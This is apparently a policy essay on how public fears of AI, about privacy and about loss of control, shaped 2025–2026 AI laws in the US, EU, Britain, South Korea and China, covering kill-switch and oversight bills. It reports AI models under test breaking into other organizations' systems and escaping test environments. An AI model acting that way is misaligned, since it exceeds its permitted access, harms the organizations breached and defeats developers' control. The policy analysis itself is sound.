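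It is harder to judge whether public opinion explains laws on catastrophic harm. Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, yet only three states have passed such laws, all with Democratic governors and legislatures. If voters' wishes were decisive, some Republican states would probably have acted too, because similar shares of both parties want government to keep AI under human control. Republican states have passed other AI laws. Babwah Brennen counts eight states under full Republican control that passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in 2026, compared with six under full Democratic control. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, also reports interest from both parties.

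Babwah Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have steered states toward laws on child safety and data centers, although both subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws he considered too burdensome, but he said the federal government should not override state laws on those two subjects. A Republican legislator whose voters fear both chatbots and runaway AI could therefore support child safety rules for chatbots without defying the president.

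Strong pressure from voters is also unlikely to have produced the California and New York laws, because both states enacted them in 2025, when few Americans placed AI among their top issues. The sponsors may nevertheless have shared the public's fear.

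## Did alarm about uncontrolled AI redirect Congress in 2026?

In September 2026, members of Congress from both parties warned that AI could escape human control, but by early December Congress had passed no law to prevent it. Some members had started work on the problem months earlier, so the alarm did not put it on their agenda, but it helped revive their bills and may have made later ones stricter.

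The table places the main events beside the share of people who put AI among their top five issues in Navigator Research's polls.

| Date | Companies and events | Congress and the White House | AI a top-five issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | Trump's order against state AI laws | 7% |
| March 2026 | | Senate Republicans propose studying loss of control | – |
| April | Anthropic announces its Mythos model | | – |
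| June | | First draft of the FRONTIER Act | – |
| July | First disclosures of break-ins by AI models | AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act | – |
| August | More disclosures | Voluntary security review of new models | 11% |
| September | Company leaders call for slower development | Bill to ban superintelligence; White House Accord | 16% |
| October | Anthropic's own draft bill leaks | Senator Cantwell's principles for AI | 21% |
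| November–December | | Democrats win Congress; SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | – |

### Bills that came before the alarm

In March, Senate Republicans proposed a Department of Energy program to study the risks of the most advanced AI, including loss of control, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A month later, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a marked change in the policy debate after that, especially among Trump administration officials who had dismissed the national security risks. The administration was soon influencing which models companies released. According to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request, then got its approval for a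 broad launch in early July.

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law on advanced AI. Illinois legislators had just passed their own bill on the subject, and the White House had issued an order on AI security, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

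The wish to override state laws may help explain why Congress took up loss of control. A legislator who mainly wanted to spare companies from following several sets of state rules would still have needed a federal rule to replace them. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a new version of their proposal as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on catastrophic harm as examples of what the act would override. The act's definition of catastrophic risk is very close to California's, and both mention a model evading the control of its developer or user.

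Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in late June to make developers report AI incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). On July 23, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off those systems. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

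News reports presented the bill as a reaction to events at OpenAI. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the bill came days after the company disclosed a serious cyber incident involving its models. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting stamp of July 13, ten days before its introduction. The sponsors therefore probably finished writing it before the public heard about the incident, although they could have learned of it privately.

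### The warnings of September

From July to September, AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computer systems. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu argued that the continuing hacks made it urgent to pass his bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). When Congress returned from recess on Monday, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing on AI for all senators.

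Amodei's essay can't have started the Senate's work on a safety bill, because *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported two days before the essay appeared that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. Coxon's resignation or the summer's incidents could still have encouraged the senators.

The warnings helped members who already had a bill to promote. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they revived both the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used the moment to press for a vote on their bill to have the government test advanced AI. This fits Kingdon's idea that an event opens a policy window mainly for people who have a proposal ready.

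New proposals followed within days. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned another kill switch bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). On September 23, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Alarm could also draw attention to different goals. Solender's list of new bipartisan efforts includes a House caucus on small AI businesses, which wants to help write federal AI rules.

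### How members of Congress described AI

Lawmakers who wanted new rules mostly described AI as an agent. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote of "rogue AI agent swarms". Lieu wanted people to be able to turn off "AI systems or agents that go rogue". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) warned of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called it "science fiction come to life".

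The word "agent" alone is weak evidence that people see AI as more than a tool, because companies sell products under that name. "Rogue" and "collusive" are better evidence, because people don't normally describe tools that way.

Opponents of new rules spoke of AI more as a source of national wealth and strength, which is closer to seeing it as a tool. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against losing the race with China. In a social media post that Solender cites, President Trump called an AI takeover a "HOAX" and predicted that AI and data centers would do more for the economy than oil or the internet.

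None of these politicians described AI as a data collector. But they were reacting to break-ins or promoting bills on advanced AI, so their remarks don't show how Congress as a whole thinks of AI. The same politicians might well talk about personal data at a privacy hearing.

Politicians who saw a danger in AI also differed on what to do about it. Moran cosponsored the kill switch bill but said that AI should keep advancing, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected Trump's talk of a hoax but wanted the industry to start by regulating itself.

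### Much attention, no vote

*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but no quick way to do it. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party but was still in committee, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan (2026, *FRONTIER Act*).

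Republican leaders either opposed regulating AI or were in no hurry to do it. Johnson said of AI companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He signaled that the House would not act on AI in the four working days before its members went home to campaign. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was preparing a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but did not know whether it would advance. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing ready for a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that Tuesday, a day after Congress returned.

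Supporters of regulation also disagreed among themselves. Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, wanted to pause the development of advanced AI, while some Democrats preferred safety reviews or mandatory reports. Some Democrats and safety advocates objected to the FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so divided supporters had little chance of passing one there, even without opposition from the White House.

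At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) could identify only one AI measure that Congress might plausibly pass before the election, a "relatively toothless" one on the electricity costs of AI. In January, the Senate had passed a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Both measures deal with visible harms, since rising electricity bills are familiar to most voters and sexual deepfakes have obvious victims.

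### The White House Accord

On September 29, two weeks after dismissing an AI takeover as a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the accord is a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not just AI far more capable than people.

In December, the White House gave developers of the most advanced AI until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also agreed to form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines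 concern safety and oversight, not personal data.

The Accord resembles the independent safety standards that most Americans told Quinnipiac they wanted, but that poll came out the day after the signing, so it can't have caused the Accord. Earlier polls had found similar support for regulation, and Trump had not acted. Company leaders called for a slowdown much closer to the signing, and Johnson had said on September 15 that he and Trump were summoning AI executives to the White House. Companies may also have preferred voluntary commitments to a law with fines.

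### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 3 elections, but there is little sign that AI was the reason. In polls that autumn, voters ranked the cost of living far above AI, and neither party had a clear lead in trust on AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway.

AI may still have swung a few close races. To show this, researchers would need to find people who changed their vote, or decided to vote, because of AI. A top-five ranking isn't enough, since it doesn't show whether a voter wants stricter rules or faster development.

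The House began a six-week recess without voting on AI, despite weeks of headlines about the danger, which suggests that its leaders did not expect voters to punish inaction. Some politicians expect AI to matter more in the next presidential election. Hashim and colleagues list articles in which Moran and Trahan urge their own parties to respond to voters' worries about AI by 2028.

### Three bills in December

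Hashim and colleagues compare three bills on advanced AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
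| Who checks the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Distinctive approach to loss of control | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Binding standards and possible limits on how fast AI improves |

**The FRONTIER Act** relies most on transparency. The July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers would have to publish their safety plans and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether they were controlling catastrophic risk adequately. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict it for 45 days on a preliminary finding. After a full finding, the Secretary could issue a 90-day order and renew it if the danger remained.

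The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, but its list of definitions does not include "loss of control." A company whose model broke into another firm's network might argue that it never lost control because it could still switch the model off. That argument would be correct under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

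The test for catastrophic risk has another weakness. A company passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Under this test, someone who expects AI to cure cancer could accept a considerable chance of disaster.

Schiff released the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The act would require a license for advanced models, which Hashim and colleagues point out would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. A rule that applies only at release would do little about models that escape during testing, which is when this summer's break-ins happened.

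**The SAFE AI Act** deals with that problem more directly. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. Regulators could limit how quickly a developer's models become more capable and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. They consider the bill the strongest of the three. They criticize the 18-month wait before most of it takes effect, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once.

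The sponsors published an outline on November 19 and the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

Privacy has a minor place in these proposals. Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor Trahan's summary of the July FRONTIER Act includes any rules on personal data, although the July version would have left general state laws, such as privacy laws, in force. Suppose an AI model broke into a hospital's computers and copied a million patients' records without anyone telling it to. Under the July definition, this would be a catastrophe only if it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

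The SAFE AI Act could help those patients more, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. But it would not stop a company from deliberately collecting medical details from its own users. Someone who thinks of AI as a data collector would find little in these bills to address their main worry.

The alarm may have most clearly affected how strict the proposals are. In June, the leading bipartisan draft would have overridden state laws for three years. By December, no major bill would override stronger state laws, and one would allow limits on how fast AI improves. The election could also explain much of this change, since Democrats will soon need fewer Republican votes. Trahan's original Republican partner, Obernolte, was not a formal sponsor of her revised bill.

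### Did privacy, children and jobs lose attention?

Some groups that usually work on other problems put loss of control first. On September 16, organizations including Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards and independent tests for advanced AI. They mentioned extra rules to protect children from chatbots only as a further measure deserving attention, and did not mention privacy or jobs.

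This is evidence of a shift in emphasis, but it comes from one letter about one kind of law. The same groups may also have lobbied for children's privacy that week. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for dealing with both catastrophic risks and other harms from AI, rather than treating them as alternatives (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

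No bill on loss of control got a House vote before the election, so these bills did not take votes away from privacy bills. They could have taken up staff time, committee hearings and news coverage, but nobody appears to have counted these by subject for 2026. Hung and colleagues' data on federal documents stop in January, too early to show whether privacy's share fell.

Other AI subjects also drew lawmakers' attention. In the first week of December, committees in both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings on the chips once Democrats take over in January. A scandal involving a well-known executive could easily take up more of a committee's time than either privacy or loss of control.

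### Who led whom?

Events and people in the AI industry explain the timing better than public opinion does. Members introduced the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act in July, but most of the rise in the share of people who ranked AI as a top issue came after August. Voters could have been reacting to the same incidents as Congress, or to what politicians said about those incidents.

Lawmakers mostly cited experts and incidents. Schiff wrote that "AI experts and industry executives" were sending a clear message, and that he had been hearing about an existential threat for years. Representative Don Beyer mentioned recent incidents and experts' warnings when he released the SAFE AI Act outline. Representative Sara Jacobs did mention Americans' concern about unchecked AI, but she also cited models that "break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release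 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Politicians have reasons to credit experts in public, so these statements don't rule out attention to polls.

The public's influence may have been slower and more general. Most Americans had supported strict rules on advanced AI since at least 2023, so it was fairly safe for a member of either party to sponsor such a bill. That support does not explain why so many members spoke up in September rather than a year earlier.

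Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower AI development. These company leaders got attention, but Congress still did not vote. Companies may have more influence over the details of legislation. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to block than they already were.

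Johnson is a large part of the reason there was no vote before the election, because he openly opposed quick regulation and could keep bills off the House floor. But no bill had enough declared support to show that it would have passed without him. Delay was also less risky politically because most people who wanted regulation did not rank AI among their top issues. From January, Democratic leaders will decide which bills get a vote, but Trump can veto whatever passes, and supporters of regulation still disagree on whether to ban superintelligence or regulate it.

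## Do countries with different fears pass different AI laws?

Public worry about AI is a poor predictor of a country's AI laws. In early 2025, South Koreans were the least worried in a survey of 25 countries, yet their parliament had just passed a broad AI law. Americans and Italians were the most worried, but Italy was already subject to the European Union's AI Act, while the US Congress had passed nothing comparable.

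It is harder to test whether particular fears lead to particular laws, because the main international polls have many more questions about AI in general than about privacy or loss of control.

### Who worries most?

The Pew Research Center also asks people outside the United States whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers from 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited, and 42% felt both equally. The table shows the answers for nine of the countries and the share of people in each who trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

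| Country | Mainly concerned | Trust their country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% |
| Greece | 47% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 57% |
| France | 35% | 47% |
| Germany | 29% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 41% |
| India | 19% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 55% |

Across the nine EU member states in the survey, the median share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 35%, almost the same as for all 25 countries. Germany and Italy differ by 21 points on this measure but have the same AI Act.

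Trust in regulators may reflect politics more than AI rules. In most of the countries, people who supported the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

Two surveys from September 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that in Pew's newest survey, which covered 37 countries, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them, and concern had grown in some places. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) adds that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than those in middle-income countries. Less than a week later, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant,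 2026) reported that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup poll.

Both can be right, since someone can expect AI to cost jobs and still feel positive about it overall. Question wording also matters. In Pew's 2025 survey, mainly excited people outnumbered mainly concerned ones only in Israel and South Korea, but in 15 countries the largest group felt both equally. A differently worded question could count many of these people as positive. The polls agree that people in Western countries are more worried, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry there in Gallup's data too.

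### Why country rankings can mislead

Some differences between countries come from how pollsters reach people. Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries and face to face in ten, but in the United States and Australia, most or all participants could answer online. These two countries were among the three most worried, perhaps partly because people admit gloomy views more readily online than to an interviewer.

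Online polls also miss people who seldom use the internet, and these people often feel differently about AI. In Greece, 52% of people who were online less often were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 20% of those who were online almost constantly. A poll that reached only heavy internet users would make Greeks seem much less concerned than they are. The polling firm Ipsos surveys people online, and in several poorer countries its samples are more urban, educated and well-off than the population.

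People who don't answer can also distort a ranking of countries. About a quarter of Indians surveyed didn't answer Pew's question about whether they were more concerned or excited about AI, compared with about 1% of South Koreans. Mainly concerned people made up 19% of all Indians surveyed, but 26% of those who answered.

People in some countries are also more inclined to agree with any statement a pollster reads out, or to choose the ends of a scale. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that across 30 countries in 2025, an average of 52% said products and services that use AI excited them, and 53% said these products and services made them nervous. Many people may really feel both, but a country whose people tend to agree with everything would rank high on both, whatever they thought of AI.

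Translation is another problem because the English word "concerned" can mean anything from mildly uneasy to alarmed, and a translator has to choose a word that may be stronger or weaker. The phrase "losing control" is harder to translate because it is ambiguous even in English.

How worried Germans appear to be about AI depends heavily on the survey question. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli analyzed a German government survey from June 2023 in which about 70% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that they feared AI would become uncontrollable. Two years later, only 29% of Germans told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI. Germans may have become calmer, but people can also fear a bad outcome while being just as excited about the technology.

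None of these problems is likely to explain the whole 34-point gap between Americans and South Koreans, but they could easily explain a four-point gap between Britain and France.

### Privacy outside the United States

In a study published in 2023, Kelley and colleagues at Google surveyed about 10,000 people in ten countries on how AI would affect privacy and why. More people expected AI to reduce privacy than to improve it. Respondents said that AI depends on collecting large amounts of data, that people often have no real chance to refuse, and that companies, governments or criminals could misuse the data.

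None of these reasons requires AI to act for itself. The respondents described AI as something that people and institutions use to gather data, an idea that Americans rarely mentioned when researchers asked them what AI is like. But Kelley and colleagues asked about privacy directly, so we can't tell from their results how often people think of AI this way unprompted.

Privacy worries vary with who holds the data. Across the 30 countries in Ipsos' 2025 survey, 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, but 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The technology news site TNW reported in 2026 that more than three quarters of people in an international poll by the research company Public First thought it important to keep their data inside their own country. This could reflect fear of foreign governments as much as a wish for privacy. A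 rule that keeps data in the country does not stop a domestic company or police force from misusing it.

In a 2025 survey by Eurobarometer, the EU's official opinion poll, 84% of people agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This is weak evidence of overwhelming support for privacy rules, because the statement combined two goals that few people would oppose, and respondents didn't have to give up anything to agree with it.

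### What worries people in Britain

The most detailed British evidence comes from *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, conducted it with the Alan Turing Institute. The two institutes drew the sample from a randomly selected panel and included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds.

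The researchers asked about eight uses of AI, such as cancer scans, driverless cars and chatbots, rather than AI in general. Across these uses, people worried most about relying too much on technology instead of professional judgment, about errors, and about decisions that nobody explains. The first worry is closest to a fear of losing human autonomy. None of the eight uses was an advanced AI system that escapes its developers' control, so the survey can't show how Britons would rank that danger.

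People generally thought the benefits of police facial recognition outweighed the concerns. Concern was higher among Black people (57%) and Asian people (52%) than among the public as a whole (39%). The main fear was more specific than surveillance: 54% of the public and 66% of Black people worried about false accusations. A legislator who looked only at the national average could conclude that voters were comfortable with the technology and overlook the people most worried about its mistakes.

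Concern about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% in 2022–23 to 59%, although only 18% of people had heard of it. Most respondents must therefore have formed their opinion while answering the survey. Their answers may help predict how they would react if a scandal drew their attention to the system, but put little pressure on members of Parliament before then.

In the survey, 72% of respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. More than three quarters thought it very important that government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, have powers to keep AI safe. Yet Britain had no comprehensive AI law when the survey came out in 2025.

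### How two kinds of fear entered Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses both surveillance and the dangers of very capable AI, but its rules on the two have different histories.

The Act's rules on surveillance include several bans. Companies and governments may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security footage. They may not use AI to infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans harmful "social scoring", which means judging people by their behavior or character and treating them worse in unrelated parts of life. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime.

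A second set of rules covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's introduction mentions problems of control and of alignment with human intent. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four risks they should assess.

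The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already included limits on live facial recognition and social scoring, but no specific rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by purpose, so a system for screening job applicants would face strict rules, while a model that could screen applicants, write poems and plan a cyberattack did not fit any one category.

Specialists noticed the lack of rules on general-purpose AI before most voters had used a chatbot. Campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute, asked for such rules in 2021, and national governments started drafting some before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules, partly to protect European AI companies. Negotiators agreed in December on light duties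 for most general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

This sequence fits Kingdon's account of agenda-setting better than the idea that lawmakers were simply responding to voters. Specialists had a proposal ready, and ChatGPT made it urgent. Public alarm may have helped the Parliament resist the three governments. But Germany's government was one of the three, even though 70% of Germans had said that summer that they feared uncontrollable AI.

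### Did the law come before the fear?

Europe's privacy rules are much older than its debate about AI. The EU passed a data protection directive in 1995, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights later made the protection of personal data a right in itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already limited some fully automated decisions about people.

These institutions made it easier to regulate surveillance by AI. The EU can pass laws only where its treaties allow it, and one treaty article covers personal data. That article is the legal basis for the Act's limits on police facial recognition. No article covers AI that escapes human control, so the EU based the rest of the Act on its power to keep rules consistent across the single market. Officials could also consult data protection authorities and build on decades of court cases.

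The same history may have shaped what Europeans expect. Someone who has spent years clicking on consent notices and reading about fines for technology companies may assume that a regulator should protect their data from AI. In that case, both the AI Act and the public's wishes would come partly from older laws. Researchers could test this by tracking opinion in a country before and after it passed its first data protection law, but polls on AI started too late for the EU.

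Public opinion within Europe is not clear evidence either way. In the nine EU states that Pew surveyed, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, the same as across all 25 countries. Italians and Greeks trust their regulators less than we would expect if strong data protection reliably created trust.

### Fear and support for regulation in Germany

The German survey can help show whether people who fear uncontrollable AI are more likely to want stricter laws. Interviewers telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over in June 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal. Cremaschi and colleagues used the answers to build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow between two answers means one helps predict the other.

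Fear of uncontrollable AI was closely linked to opinions of the EU's planned rules. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared it, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

The study reports that fear of uncontrollable AI explains 87.7% of the variance in opinions of the EU rules. This figure seems to describe how much fear drives the network's predictions, which vary much less than people's actual answers. It cannot be fear's share of the variation in the answers themselves, because the percentages above, combined with the number of people at each level of fear, imply that fear accounts for only about 9% of the variation in who called the rules too weak.

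Fear had almost no effect on whether people in the study wanted any legal requirements for AI, explaining only 0.4% of the variance. Support was about 91% among the most fearful and 88% among the least. Since 90% of all respondents were in favor, fear had little room to raise support further. Voting intention mattered a little more, with support at 94% on the left and 88% on the right.

These results suggest that fear of losing control may have more effect on how strict a law people want than on whether they want one. But only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's plans, so few can have known what the rules contained. The study can't establish whether people want stricter rules because they fear uncontrollable AI, or fear it because they think nobody is regulating it properly. It also covers only Germany, where attitudes to AI differ from those in Italy or Greece.

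### Britain, South Korea and China

Comparing the EU with Britain, South Korea and China helps separate public worry from other influences. The table uses Pew's 2025 figures for worry.

| Place | Mainly concerned about AI | Personal data and surveillance | Advanced AI and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 35% (median of nine countries) | GDPR, plus bans in the AI Act | Binding duties for models with systemic risk |
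| Britain | 39% | Data protection law inherited from the EU | Voluntary testing by a government institute |
| South Korea | 16% | General data protection law | Safety duties for the largest models |
| China | Not surveyed | Data protection law that restrains companies more than the state | Named in a voluntary national framework |

Britain is the clearest case of similar fears leading to different laws. Its people are about as worried as other Europeans, and most want more regulation. But Britain left the EU before the AI Act, kept its existing data protection law, and relied on existing regulators for AI. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but companies take part voluntarily. In January 2025 the government published a plan to expand the use of AI, and a minister argued that a fearful public had sometimes failed to grasp what science could offer. The government therefore knew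 that people were worried, and responded partly by trying to reassure them.

Ipsos' *The British reserve* describes the British public in 2026 as cautious about AI. Across 32 countries, an average of 80% wanted companies to disclose their use of AI, and the share in Britain was higher.

**South Korea** passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It promotes the AI industry, but also makes companies label AI-generated content and take extra care with systems that affect people's health, jobs or loans. South Koreans do have worries for the law to address. Few were mainly concerned about AI, but 61% told Pew they were as concerned as they were excited. Lawmakers can also regulate a technology they like, because clear rules may help companies sell it.

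**China** has regulated AI quickly without competitive national elections. Its Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021, and rules on generative AI followed in 2023. The 2023 rules protect personal data, but they also require services to follow the Communist Party's line on political content, which reflects the government's fears more than the public's.

The Chinese public can still have some influence. In 2019 a law professor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for making visitors scan their faces, and the case attracted wide attention while officials were preparing the data protection law. But it is hard to measure how worried people in China are, partly because they may be reluctant to criticize official policy to a pollster. The published data are also patchy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes Ipsos figures for China in 2025 that may be missing from Ipsos's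 own reports.

All four have general data protection laws, despite large differences in public worry and political systems. They differ much more on advanced AI. Privacy may look like a higher priority than loss of control partly because lawmakers had older privacy laws to copy but no established laws on advanced AI.

### What 33 parliaments say about AI and work

Speeches can show whether politicians in more worried countries at least talk about AI as a greater danger. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) studied about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 speeches. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with work, and human coders checked samples of its decisions.

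The study therefore covers only AI and work. A speech about AI escaping human control or about police cameras would not count unless it also mentioned something like jobs or workers' rights. The results can't show whether parliaments gave more attention to privacy or to loss of control.

Losing jobs and income made up 53.1% of the threats in these speeches. Control over workers, including monitoring, made up 19.5%, followed by falling behind in the AI economy (14.8%) and skills gaps (12.5%). These shares are less reliable than the study's main results because they come from an exploratory analysis in which software grouped similar summaries and the researchers named the groups.

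The remedies politicians proposed did not match the threats very well. Of the responses they mentioned, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping people and companies adopt it. Regulation made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for workers, such as income support, only 2.3%. Even within regulation, the largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative work and media (36.1%), ahead of protecting workers from losing their jobs (27.2%). Rules on workplace algorithms and human oversight came last, at 13%.

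National differences in worry only partly explain these speeches. Politicians in Italy and Spain more often described AI as a threat to work, while those in Germany more often described it as an opportunity, which roughly fits Pew's ranking. But speeches in the United States and Canada also leaned strongly toward opportunity, even though 50% of Americans and 45% of Canadians were mainly concerned about AI.

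Party mattered more. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view called AI a threat to work. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunity in 80–86% of theirs. Governing parties were also more positive than opposition parties, perhaps because they have to answer for economic growth.

The radical right is the most surprising case. Earlier research that Chueri and Törnberg cite found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to support radical-right parties, so these parties have an obvious reason to campaign against job losses from AI. Instead, they have mostly talked about competitiveness and national strength. Parties seem to fit AI into the arguments they already make, even when many of their voters have reason to fear it.

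## What are the consequences of legislating from public mental models?

A law that treats AI as a data collector can leave people unprotected when an AI system acts badly, while a law that treats AI as an agent can leave their personal information exposed. Some measures reduce both dangers. Treating AI as an agent may also affect who pays for harm, because people who blame a machine sometimes shift part of that blame to the victim. So far, researchers have seen this shift in blame only in experiments.

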